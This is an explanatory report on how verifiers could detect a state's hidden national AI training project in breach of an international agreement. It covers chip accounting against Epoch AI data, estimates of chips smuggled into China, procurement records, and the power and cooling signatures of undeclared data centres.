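# Detecting a hidden national AI project: what verification can find and how the chance of a miss is estimated

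## What a hidden national AI project is and what would count as detecting it

In a hidden national AI project, a state directs the development of advanced artificial intelligence in breach of an international agreement and conceals the work from the other parties. The concept comes from arms control, where governments have for decades had to judge whether a treaty partner is secretly building a weapon it has renounced. Researchers apply it to AI because several proposals would have states cap, license or pause development of the most capable systems, and few governments would comply if they suspected a rival was not doing so. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, argue that states are much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare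 governments that lack verification to players in the prisoner's dilemma, who would both gain from cooperating but fail to do so.

The definition excludes companies that deceive their own governments, states that withdraw from an agreement and build openly, and the secret military AI work that large powers may lawfully do today because no agreement forbids it. A government that knowingly lets a firm exceed a limit is a borderline case, and an estimate that includes such cases will be higher than one that does not.

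### Why limits on AI are usually limits on computing power

AI systems acquire most of their abilities in training, when computers gradually adjust billions of numerical settings until the system performs well on a very large body of data. Training takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, which developers measure in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Wasil and colleagues put the training of the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP, and the largest training runs since then have used more. Ordinary processors would take far too long to do this much arithmetic, so developers use thousands of specialised chips, linked so that they all work on one model at once.

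Analysts use one of those chips, the Nvidia H100, as a common unit and measure mixed stocks of hardware in H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal in computing power to one H100. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training, and a well-run cluster achieves perhaps 40% of that. Over 100 days, one chip then completes about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs roughly 29,000 H100e. Including its share of servers, networking and cooling, each chip draws around 1.4 kilowatts, so the run needs about 40 megawatts, or what some 30,000 American homes use. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs a tenth of this, or about 3,000 chips and 4 megawatts.

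A project of any size needs power, somewhere to house and cool its machines, and chips, which come from very few factories. It also needs specialists to repair the cluster, which breaks down constantly, and to decide what to train on it.

Drafters of proposed limits have focused on computing power because the other ingredients, data and algorithms, are hard to count. Harack and colleagues point out that "compute" (AI chips and the computing power they provide) is a physical asset, which makes it easier to control than data or algorithms. An engineer can memorise an algorithm and take it across a border. A limit may cap the floating-point operations (FLOP) used in any one training run, or the capacity of any one data centre. Wasil and colleagues consider both, but they defend FLOP thresholds only as a relatively straightforward measure among imperfect ones.

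The calculation does not show where the chips are. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train a large model across several distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, a project drawing 40 megawatts could occupy one conspicuous building or ten inconspicuous ones, and a rule that covered only large sites would miss the smaller buildings.

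### Monitoring, verification and intelligence assessment

Monitoring means collecting evidence, such as satellite images, electricity readings, customs records and an inspector's count of server racks. Verification means judging from all the evidence whether a party is keeping an agreement. An intelligence assessment is broader than either, and a government will make one whether or not an agreement exists. In it, analysts estimate what another state is doing and what it intends, and state how sure they are.

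A monitoring system may work perfectly and record unexplained electricity demand beside a military base, but whether the record points to a violation depends on what the agreement forbids and how the state explains the demand. An intelligence service may conclude that a project probably exists on the word of an informant whom it can never name. Its own government can act on that conclusion but will have trouble persuading anyone else.

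Methods of gathering evidence also differ in whether they need the suspected state's cooperation. National technical means are a state's own collection tools, such as satellites and signals interception, which it uses without the other side's permission. Wasil and colleagues also include whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Cooperative methods need the consent of the state being examined. Harack and colleagues call that state the Prover and the state that checks it the Verifier. They expect unilateral methods to show the broad outlines of a rival's investment in computing and power, but to be of limited use for learning what the computers are doing. Detecting a hidden project still depends heavily on unilateral methods, because a state is unlikely to volunteer evidence about a site whose existence it denies.

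### Correct declarations and complete declarations

Most of this subject depends on a distinction from nuclear safeguards, between a correct declaration and a complete one. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement declares its nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The declaration is correct if the listed material is present in the stated amounts and put to the stated use, and complete if it lists everything it should. Inspectors can test correctness by weighing, sampling and sealing material at the listed places, but completeness concerns places they haven't been told about.

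In its early decades the IAEA concentrated in practice on whether states' declarations were correct. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run an undeclared enrichment programme, some of it at a site they had been visiting. In 1997 the agency's member states approved an Additional Protocol that widened its access and its sources of information. For a state that has only the older kind of agreement, the IAEA's yearly conclusion is still that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The agency extends this conclusion to *all* nuclear material only where the protocol is in force and a wider evaluation has found no indication of undeclared material or activities.

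For AI, a declared site is a data centre that a state has reported under an agreement, and an undeclared site is one it has not reported. Wasil and colleagues say a verification system would have to catch two violations, unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. These correspond only roughly to correctness and completeness, because an operator can pass off a forbidden training run at a declared data centre as permitted work, so the state has reported the building but not the activity.

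To detect a hidden project, a verifier mainly has to establish whether a country has declared all its relevant sites. This is harder than checking the computations at known sites, which much technical work on AI verification has concentrated on. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would install special verification hardware in data centres. This hardware can monitor only machines whose location the verifier knows, so it could work flawlessly in every declared building in a country and still reveal nothing directly about an undeclared one.

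Checks on declared sites still help the search for a hidden project, because its chips may have been diverted, meaning moved out of the recorded supply into undeclared use. Diversion can leave a gap in the records, such as a shipment that never reached its stated buyer or a hall with fewer racks than the declaration lists. An error in a declaration may therefore be the first sign that the declaration is incomplete. Checking for completeness has no clear end point, however. An inspector can finish counting the chips on a list, but a search team that has looked into a hundred warehouses has ruled out only those warehouses.

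### What the question "would it be detected?" leaves open

Whether the United States would detect a hidden Chinese AI project, or China an American one, depends on the size of the project, the deadline for detection, who must detect it, and the standard of evidence. If the question leaves these unstated, two competent analysts could agree about every fact and still answer "almost certainly" and "probably not".

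A project's size has the most obvious effect on how easily it can be detected. By the arithmetic above, 3,000 H100e draw about 4 megawatts, and 300,000 draw about 400 megawatts, the output of a mid-sized power station. Wasil and colleagues caution that coarse measurements of energy use may reveal only large violations.

Detection is useful only if it comes in time. Wasil and colleagues ask for "early" warning, meaning before the violator has gained any meaningful unauthorised advantage. A discovery made after the state has trained and copied its system may fail that test. A state can also use fewer chips by training for longer. The run of 10²⁶ FLOP that takes 29,000 H100e for 100 days takes fewer than 10,000 over 300 days. The slower project has a smaller footprint but stays exposed for three times as long, so it is not obvious in general which of the two is easier to find.

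The intelligence services of a great power, an international inspectorate and a small country without its own satellites will see different evidence of a hidden project. A government that finds one may also keep the finding secret to protect its source.

The standard of evidence for detection may be suspicion, confidence or proof. Suspicion is enough to justify a closer look, and a single odd thermal image might raise it. Confidence means that the analysts believe the project exists and would advise their government accordingly. Proof is evidence that allies, an international body or a sceptical public could examine. Evidence that convinces them could take years longer to obtain, or might never be found.

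With all four in place, the question has an answer, at least in principle. For example, if a state were running 30,000 H100e at undeclared sites, how likely is it that American intelligence agencies would conclude with high confidence that it was doing so within twelve months of the start? The answer is a detection probability, the chance that a project of a given size is found within a given time, if it exists. That probability might double if the agencies only had to suspect the project, even though the project and the satellites would be the same.

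A lower standard raises the false alarm rate, which is the chance that the same evidence would point to a project when there is none. An agency that treats every unexplained power line as a sign of a secret data centre will detect nearly all secret data centres, but it will also mistake some aluminium smelters for them. A detection probability is therefore hard to interpret without a false alarm rate. It is also easy to misread, because it assumes that the project exists. If an agency has a 90% chance of finding a project that exists and its search finds nothing, the chance that one exists is not necessarily 10%, because it also depends on how likely the project was before the search.

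### The nuclear yardstick and why AI has no equivalent

The IAEA faced the same vagueness and resolved it with numbers. The objective of its standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, is the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. A significant quantity is the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. The agency sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The goals for timely detection are based on how long a state would need to turn each material into a weapon. They are one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors report what they find, and the agency's board decides whether a state has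 failed to comply. The board can then take the case to the UN Security Council.

The figures are conventions, and people have disputed them. In the 1990s, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a skilled designer needs far less than 8 kilograms of plutonium and that the IAEA should cut its values to about an eighth. But plutonium's critical mass hasn't changed since 1945, so a figure that was roughly right when the IAEA adopted it is still roughly right.

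A significant quantity of computing power would be the smallest amount with which a state could build the kind of system that the agreement is meant to prevent. There is no agreed description of that system, which is harder to define than a device that explodes. The amount also shrinks over time, because researchers keep finding algorithms that reach a given capability with less computing power. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

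Suppose the negotiators in the earlier example settle on 29,000 H100e as the quantity that matters. If the compute needed for the same job halves every eight months, about 3,600 H100e would be enough two years later. At the fast end of the range it would be about 1,000, and at the slow end about 9,000. These estimates differ by a factor of nearly nine, and even the highest makes the original figure obsolete.

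The extrapolation may be too steep. The estimate covers the initial training of language models in a period of open and well-funded research, and an agreement that curbed research as well as chips might slow the trend. A small covert team would also have to find the improvements itself or steal them. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out techniques that improve a model after its initial training, some of which cost little. Harack and colleagues assume the worst case, that progress may be rapid and may drastically increase what a given amount of compute can do, and look for verification methods that would still work. That seems prudent for designing a treaty, but it is less helpful to an analyst who has to give a probability and so needs an estimate rather than a worst case.

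A detection probability for AI therefore needs a date as well as a project size. A 95% chance of finding a project of 30,000 H100e may be accurate, but it may no longer be the relevant figure when someone uses it if a project a tenth as large has become dangerous by then.

### What governments have agreed by the end of 2026

No treaty limits frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Researchers have proposed treaties, governments apply export controls on their own authority, and the United States and China have begun to talk about AI.

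China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, when Xi Jinping visited Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements. The main difference is that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". The quoted passages provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and for a line of communication, but they set no limits.

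In November, the US and China added little that anyone could verify. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how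 anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding also concerns the use of AI in war, so it would not limit what a state could train.

The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from UDN. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article of 24 November, still gave the month as November. No public account of the session seems to have appeared by early December, so it is uncertain whether it took place and, if it did, what the outcome was.

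Export controls are the closest thing to a working limit on computing power, and the United States tightened them unilaterally just before the summit. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Such controls generate records that would help an analyst count chips, but they do not require China to declare anything. A Chinese laboratory that evades them violates American rules but no commitment made by its own government, so a secret Chinese cluster of smuggled chips would not currently be a hidden project in the sense used here.

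Neither the United States nor China looks close to accepting a limit. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The evidence on China comes from advisers, not the government. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report on a forum in Hong Kong, says prominent Chinese experts rejected the calls to slow AI that the heads of the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI had renewed on 30 November. One of the experts, Gong Ke, did favour safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation.

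No agreement is in force, so every published probability of a hidden project is conditional on stated assumptions about the scenario. These include what the agreement forbids, how many chips the state held when it signed, and what inspectors may visit. The figures for covert projects in the AI 2040 scenario, published in 2026, also depend on such assumptions.

### The order of an assessment

Once an analyst has settled on a state, an agreement and a date, they work through a series of questions in order, because each answer narrows the next question. The first is how much computing power could be missing. The analyst estimates how many chips the state could have made, bought or smuggled, then subtracts those whose whereabouts are known. The remainder is the most computing power the project could have. If that is well below what a dangerous project would need, much of the remaining search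 is less urgent.

The analyst next asks where that computing power could be. A missing stock of 5,000 chips fits in many more places than one of 500,000, so the bound on chips determines which buildings and power supplies are worth checking. The analyst then identifies who would know about the project, namely the engineers, builders, suppliers and officials that a project of that size would need, and estimates the chance that one of them talks or that their messages expose them.

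Inspectors visiting declared sites may find that chips are missing, or account for chips that had seemed missing. The value of these visits depends on how much the other methods have left unexplained, so it can be judged only after those methods have been used.

Multiplying the chances that each method misses a project gives the chance that all of them miss it only if the methods fail independently. Three independent methods that each miss a project half the time would together miss it one time in eight. But a state that is very good at secrecy can silence informants, disguise the building and falsify records all at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which one circumstance makes several detection methods fail together, and the true chance of a miss may then be much closer to one half than to one eighth. The analyst has to allow for this before stating the residual probability, which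 is the chance that a hidden project exists after a search has found nothing. A government must weigh that probability when it decides how much doubt to accept.

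## Estimating how many AI chips could be missing

The ceiling on a hidden project's computing power comes from bookkeeping. From the AI chips that factories have produced, analysts subtract those they can trace to an owner and those that have failed or gone for scrap:

*hidden stock ≤ chips produced − chips traced − chips lost*

Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts for plutonium and uranium, and call the difference between the books and the physical stock "material unaccounted for". A difference in the chip accounts may come from late paperwork, chips waiting in a warehouse or a counting mistake rather than theft, so the ceiling on the number of hidden chips can be far above the true number.

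Even losses must be counted carefully, because a chip that its owner has written off may still work. Epoch AI, a research institute, assumes in the *Methodology* for its data on chip owners that CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, retired about half of its 17,000 chips from 2022 during the following year. That assumption is good enough for a market study, but it doesn't establish where the retired chips went. A verifier would want to see a dead chip before subtracting it from the total.

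### Why many proposals follow the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and ways of verifying them. Seven include a register of chip locations, and six would track chips from production onwards. Most would also use satellites to look for secret sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking is more dependable.

Their main reason is that few companies can make an advanced AI chip. Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all the advanced logic, the part that does the arithmetic, and dominates the packaging that joins it to memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of plants could therefore record nearly every new chip and follow it through testing and packaging to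 a monitored data centre. The parties would refuse transfers to anyone outside the system and halt production at any factory they could not track.

Tracking chips also works better than looking for data centres if small projects become dangerous. A register works as well for 100 chips as for 100,000, while small data centres are hard to tell from ordinary buildings. One of the eight proposals would monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s. If the register covers every new chip, the parties need to search for hidden sites only once, to find chips made before the agreement began.

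The argument has gaps, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out some of them. The fewer chips are needed, the easier it is to steal enough of them in transit. Koopmanschap and Barten also assume that the controls work as designed, and don't consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. The one-time search would have to cover the millions of chips already in use.

### The million chips without an owner

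Koopmanschap and Barten apply the balance to Epoch's figures. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in China and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or to owners Epoch could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could probably trace much of the 4.5 million. That would leave "on the order of a million" chips, which they treat as a rough bound on the largest hidden cluster. They base the reduction from 4.5 million to one million on judgement and give no calculation for it. Elsewhere they estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

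They write "chips", but almost certainly mean H100e. Epoch AI's quarterly table of chip sales lists about 3 million physical chips for China up to late 2025. Half of them are H20s, which Nvidia designed to satisfy American export rules and which have about 15% of an H100's computing power. The 3 million chips convert to about 1.1 million H100e, which matches the figure for China. (The world total doesn't show which unit they used, because the physical chips in the table happen to add up to 20.7 million.) The unit matters to an analyst looking for the missing stock, because a million H100e could be 400,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips or more than six million H20s.

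The 15.7 million chips are "traced" only in the sense that Epoch AI has attributed a share of sales to each company. Nobody followed the chips themselves to their owners, and a verifier would need serial numbers to do so. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data, the institute estimates Nvidia's output by dividing the company's reported revenue by the likely price of each model, then allocates the chips among buyers. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch splits that half between Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending.

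Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, its project does not cover which country chips are in, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the 20.2 million chips. Their bound therefore assumes that none of the chips attributed to an owner are in the hidden cluster. This is reasonable when the owner is a foreign company with no reason to help the suspected state. The assumption fails if that state can give the owner orders, as the United States might with an American cloud company. In that case, the 15.7 million attributed chips also count as possible stock for the hidden project.

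### What a small counting error does

When analysts subtract one large number from another, a small error in either can be larger than the difference. A 2% error in a total of 20.2 million H100e is about 404,000 H100e. As calculated in the previous section, 29,000 H100e can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, so 404,000 could complete nearly fourteen such runs in the same time. A 2% error is also larger than any of the diversion rates in the AI 2040 estimates, which range from 0.1% to 1.4%.

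The error's effect on the remainder depends on where it occurs. If Epoch's total is 2% too low but every owner's share is right, the 4.5 million remainder is also 2% too low, or 90,000 H100e. If Epoch has attributed two percentage points too much of the total to known companies, the remainder is too low by the full 404,000. Under an agreement, inspectors would count the declared chips directly, so any undercount of production would make the remainder too low by the same number of chips.

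An accuracy of 2% would be better than Epoch AI has managed with public information. It estimated a total of 2.54 million Nvidia Blackwell chips up to October 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive gave a figure of 3 million. The shortfall is about 15%, or 1.2 million H100e. Epoch AI also first estimated that there were 2.5 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, 1.8 times the 1.4 million that Amazon later announced, an excess of about 700,000 H100e. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, its world total was also about a million H100e too high until April 2026, because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from those of "other" owners. That error was as large as the total stock that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unaccounted for.

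Some chips are always between owners. Nvidia held inventory worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, about 30% of a recent quarter's sales, and Epoch AI leaves this inventory out of its ownership figures. After a sale, weeks or months can pass before the chips are running in a data centre. The world's stock of AI chips is also growing by about 3.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI. If that pace has held through 2026, the world total is now near 67 million H100e, and a 2% error in that total is about 1.3 million H100e.

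### Estimating smuggling from the cases that came to light

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have taken them there anyway, which gives analysts a real case of missing chips to study. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many arrived in 2024 and 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

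The estimate starts from a dozen cases of alleged diversion that Epoch listed from indictments and investigative journalism. Together they come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The smallest involves a college student with six chips, while the two largest make up almost nine tenths of the total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100e. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own check of its sites had found the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference of about 50,000 chips equals about 111,000 H100e.

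Neither case is proven. The Supermicro indictment states explicitly only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, and nobody has shown that Megaspeed's missing chips went there at all. Epoch AI allows for this by assuming that between half and all of the Supermicro servers were diverted to China, and anywhere from none to all of the Megaspeed chips. It also discounts the whole list by about 20% for inaccurate reporting. To get from the known cases to the total, it divides by the share of smuggling that comes to light:

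*total smuggled = documented amount × share that is real ÷ detection rate*

Epoch calculates this with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, computes the total, and repeats this many times to show how much the results vary. A rough version can be done by hand. Applying the middle value for each allowance reduces the documented 282,000 H100e to about 150,000. If 25% of cases are detected, the total is about 600,000. At a detection rate of 10% it is 1.5 million, and at 80% it is 190,000. These results are close to the range Epoch's simulation gives for this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million with a median of 530,000.

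So the result depends mostly on the detection rate, which is the input with the least evidence behind it. Epoch bases its median of about 25% on figures for tax evasion, a quarter of which is detected, and corporate fraud, a third of which is. It prefers these to drug seizures because catching a regular smuggler can expose his earlier shipments. Epoch gives the 90% range as 10% to 80% in the report's text and 10% to 60% in a note, and says there isn't enough evidence to choose between the extremes.

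As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from the Chinese end, where dealers resell the chips. Reporters had found more than 70 distributors in one investigation and nearly 100 shops in another. Epoch assumed there were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, and that for most of the period each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It raised that upper limit for the spring and summer of 2025, when the H20 was banned and one dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million in chips. It then scaled up the result, assuming that dealers handle about 82% of the trade. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

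The two medians are close, but this is weaker support than it would be if the methods were independent. Both draw on many of the same news investigations, some cases appear in both, and nobody knows how many of the chips seen on sale are also in the indictments. Epoch combined the estimates by averaging random draws from each, which, as it notes, raises the median and narrows the range. If the two estimates share an error, the range should be wider. Epoch also calls it almost certain that the true figure exceeds 300,000, which is slightly inconsistent with an interval that starts at 290,000.

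Earlier estimates are lower than Epoch's but compatible with it. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together. Much of the gap arises because Epoch assumes that more of the smuggled chips were recent, powerful models. The three estimates are hardly independent, since both later ones build on the first.

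A hidden project would probably have a different detection rate from the smugglers of 2025. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, and dealers advertise and talk to reporters because they need customers. A state buying for itself would not need to advertise. But an agreement that registered every chip would expose gaps that journalists now find only by luck. The method also can't produce a useful estimate if investigators have found nothing, because zero divided by any detection rate is zero.

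Epoch's figures give China about 1.12 million H100e from legal purchases and its own factories, and adding the median estimate of smuggled chips brings the total to about 1.8 million at the end of 2025. Because Epoch groups all Chinese owners together, the public balance subtracts nothing for companies whose chips run ordinary commercial services, as most presumably do. Until China declares its data centres, an analyst who relies on this balance has to use the full 1.8 million as the ceiling on missing chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, but includes computing power that Chinese firms use remotely through the cloud. A balance by owner assigns chips rented abroad to the company whose data centre holds them.

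### Shipments in trade and procurement records

Public records sometimes show restricted chips being shipped or bought. C4ADS (2026), a report from an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It identifies 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia chips in the trade data, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also reports that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million as part of larger contracts, which C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) dates to between July 2025 and mid-January 2026.

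At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, the 50 shipments hold perhaps 500 chips. Adding the 56 chips in the contracts still gives less than a thousandth of Epoch's median estimate. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips that the documents name. The records are more useful for learning who is involved and what routes the chips take. The same investigation examined who ultimately owns Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and found possible ties to China.

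Buyers in these records often made little effort to hide. In an analysis for *The New York Times*, C4ADS (2024) searched more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, searched more than 3,800 military and government records and found a network of 374 companies. Many of the notices named Nvidia products and appeared on the Chinese military's own procurement channels. A state that had signed an agreement would have good reason to take such notices down, so the ease of finding chips in them now is weak evidence that it would be easy later.

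### What the balance leaves out

The most serious omission is production in the suspected state's own factories, because that state controls the records. Estimates of how many Ascend AI chips Huawei made in 2025 range from 200,000, according to the US Commerce Department, to about 805,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI estimates 800,000, or about 530,000 H100e, and suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. The department's 200,000 chips would amount to at most about 150,000 H100e. That is nearly 400,000 H100e below Epoch AI's estimate, a gap more than a dozen times the 29,000 in the earlier example.

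The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that Huawei would have produced only about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 even if it had made 800,000 chips, a "very aggressive" assumption that is double the highest public estimate. This gap matters for the commercial race, but it is less reassuring to a verifier because a hidden project doesn't have to match Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon, a much smaller Chinese designer, sold about 110,000 data-centre chips in 2025. Each is worth only about a quarter of an H100, but together they come to 29,000 H100e.

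Inspectors with access to the factories could replace these estimates with counts of wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. A plant's output is the number of wafers multiplied by the number of chips on each and by the yield, which is the share of chips that work. Yield is the easiest of the three to misstate. If a plant processed enough silicon for a million chips and reported a yield of 50% when the true figure was 55%, it would leave 50,000 working chips off its books. Inspectors could check the reported yield against records from packaging plants and memory suppliers, because every finished chip of a given model needs the same packaging and the same amount of memory. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how the institute estimates the share of advanced wafers, packaging and memory that four American chip designers use. An inspectorate could make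 the same calculation with the suppliers' actual figures. If a plant had understated its yield, the records would show more memory than the declared chips could hold.

Chips that a state acquired before the agreement are harder to account for, because no register existed when they left the factory. If the world's stock has been multiplying by 3.3 each year, about 70% of it is less than a year old and about 90% is less than two years old. Inspectors could therefore check most of a state's opening declaration against serial numbers and shipping records from just those two years, much as Nvidia did in its site check of Megaspeed. The records should cover parts as well as finished chips. Huawei imported logic dies (the cut pieces of silicon that do the computing) from TSMC until the United States tightened its controls, and a count that starts from finished chips would miss any dies still in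 storage. TSMC's delivery records would give an upper limit on their number.

The count mostly leaves out older and consumer chips. Epoch AI's Nvidia figures start in 2022, and its data doesn't cover gaming chips or several smaller manufacturers. It thinks the manufacturers it leaves out probably supply less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, but 10% would be about 2 million H100e, twice the 1 million unaccounted for. Production and sales records would supply much of the missing data on small manufacturers and old data-centre models. They would help less with gaming chips, because factory records show how many were made but not where millions of retail customers keep them, so inspectors would have to concentrate on bulk orders. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave consumer chips out of their analysis, but they warn that training methods which need less communication between machines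 could make these chips more useful to a violator.

A state could also make chips in factories it has not declared. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a plant for frontier chips is too large and complex for anyone to build covertly today, and they expect this to remain true for some years. If fewer or simpler chips become enough for a dangerous project, a simpler factory will be enough too, although it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied. In China, missing chips are more likely to come from known factories. SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, already makes AI chips with an older process and without the most advanced foreign machines, so underreporting an existing factory's output would hide more chips than building a secret plant. Wafer and machine records would help inspectors catch false output figures. To look for a secret plant, inspectors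 could account for the manufacturing equipment, so Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking the machines as well as the chips.

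## Finding an undeclared data centre

Chips missing from the accounts are useful to a hidden project only if they are running somewhere, and a building full of running chips needs electricity and gives off heat. An observer has to notice the building, recognise it as a data centre, and establish that the machines inside are doing work the agreement forbids. People often treat these three tasks as one. A satellite can photograph every large building in a country, but its operators may still not know which of them are data centres, let alone what any data centre is computing.

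### How much power a hidden project would need

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. At the same efficiency, 500,000 would draw about 650 megawatts. Other estimates differ, mainly because they count different equipment. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, calculate the peak:

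*peak power = rated power of one chip × number of chips × server overhead × building overhead*

To estimate a data centre's peak power, an analyst multiplies the chips' rated power by a server overhead of 2.03, for ordinary processors, switches and storage, and by a building overhead, for cooling and power conversion, which was 1.10 in 2025. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would draw about 156 megawatts at peak. Actual consumption is usually lower. Where Pilz and colleagues had both figures for a supercomputer, the peak was on average 1.5 times the draw during a benchmark test. An electricity meter records actual use, so an analyst who searches only for the peak figure could overlook the right building.

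Newer chips do more computing per watt, which makes a project of a given size harder to detect. Pilz and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers improved by a factor of 1.34 a year between 2019 and early 2025, and Scher and Thiergart cite a factor of 1.6 for the chips alone. Chips three years newer than the H100 would therefore need about 270 megawatts at the first rate, or 160 at the second, to deliver 500,000 H100e, instead of 650. A state that had to rely on older or weaker chips would not get this reduction in power.

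Even 160 megawatts is a large load. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimated that the world had only 110 to 225 data centres above 100 megawatts, and another 225 to 1,100 between 10 and 100 megawatts. The estimates are three years old and probably miss many Chinese sites. Other industries also use power on this scale. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines, which had a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts and individual capacities of up to 500. Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night. An analyst would have a short list of candidates for a load of 650 megawatts, but a very long one for a load of 10.

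### Signs at the site

Construction is the easiest sign to observe because satellites can photograph it without anyone's permission. The images show cleared ground, a new building and its power equipment, but a warehouse or factory under construction looks much the same. A state can avoid most of this visible work by converting an existing building. The computing hall can also be small, since 10,000 H100e fit in roughly 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch.

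Cooling equipment helps identify a large data centre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a facility drawing 10 megawatts typically has rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Rows of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building are therefore unusual enough to justify a closer look. A 1-megawatt facility usually has an air-cooled chiller, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have. A 100-kilowatt facility fits in a 12-metre container and has the same kind of air-conditioning unit as 43% of American commercial buildings.

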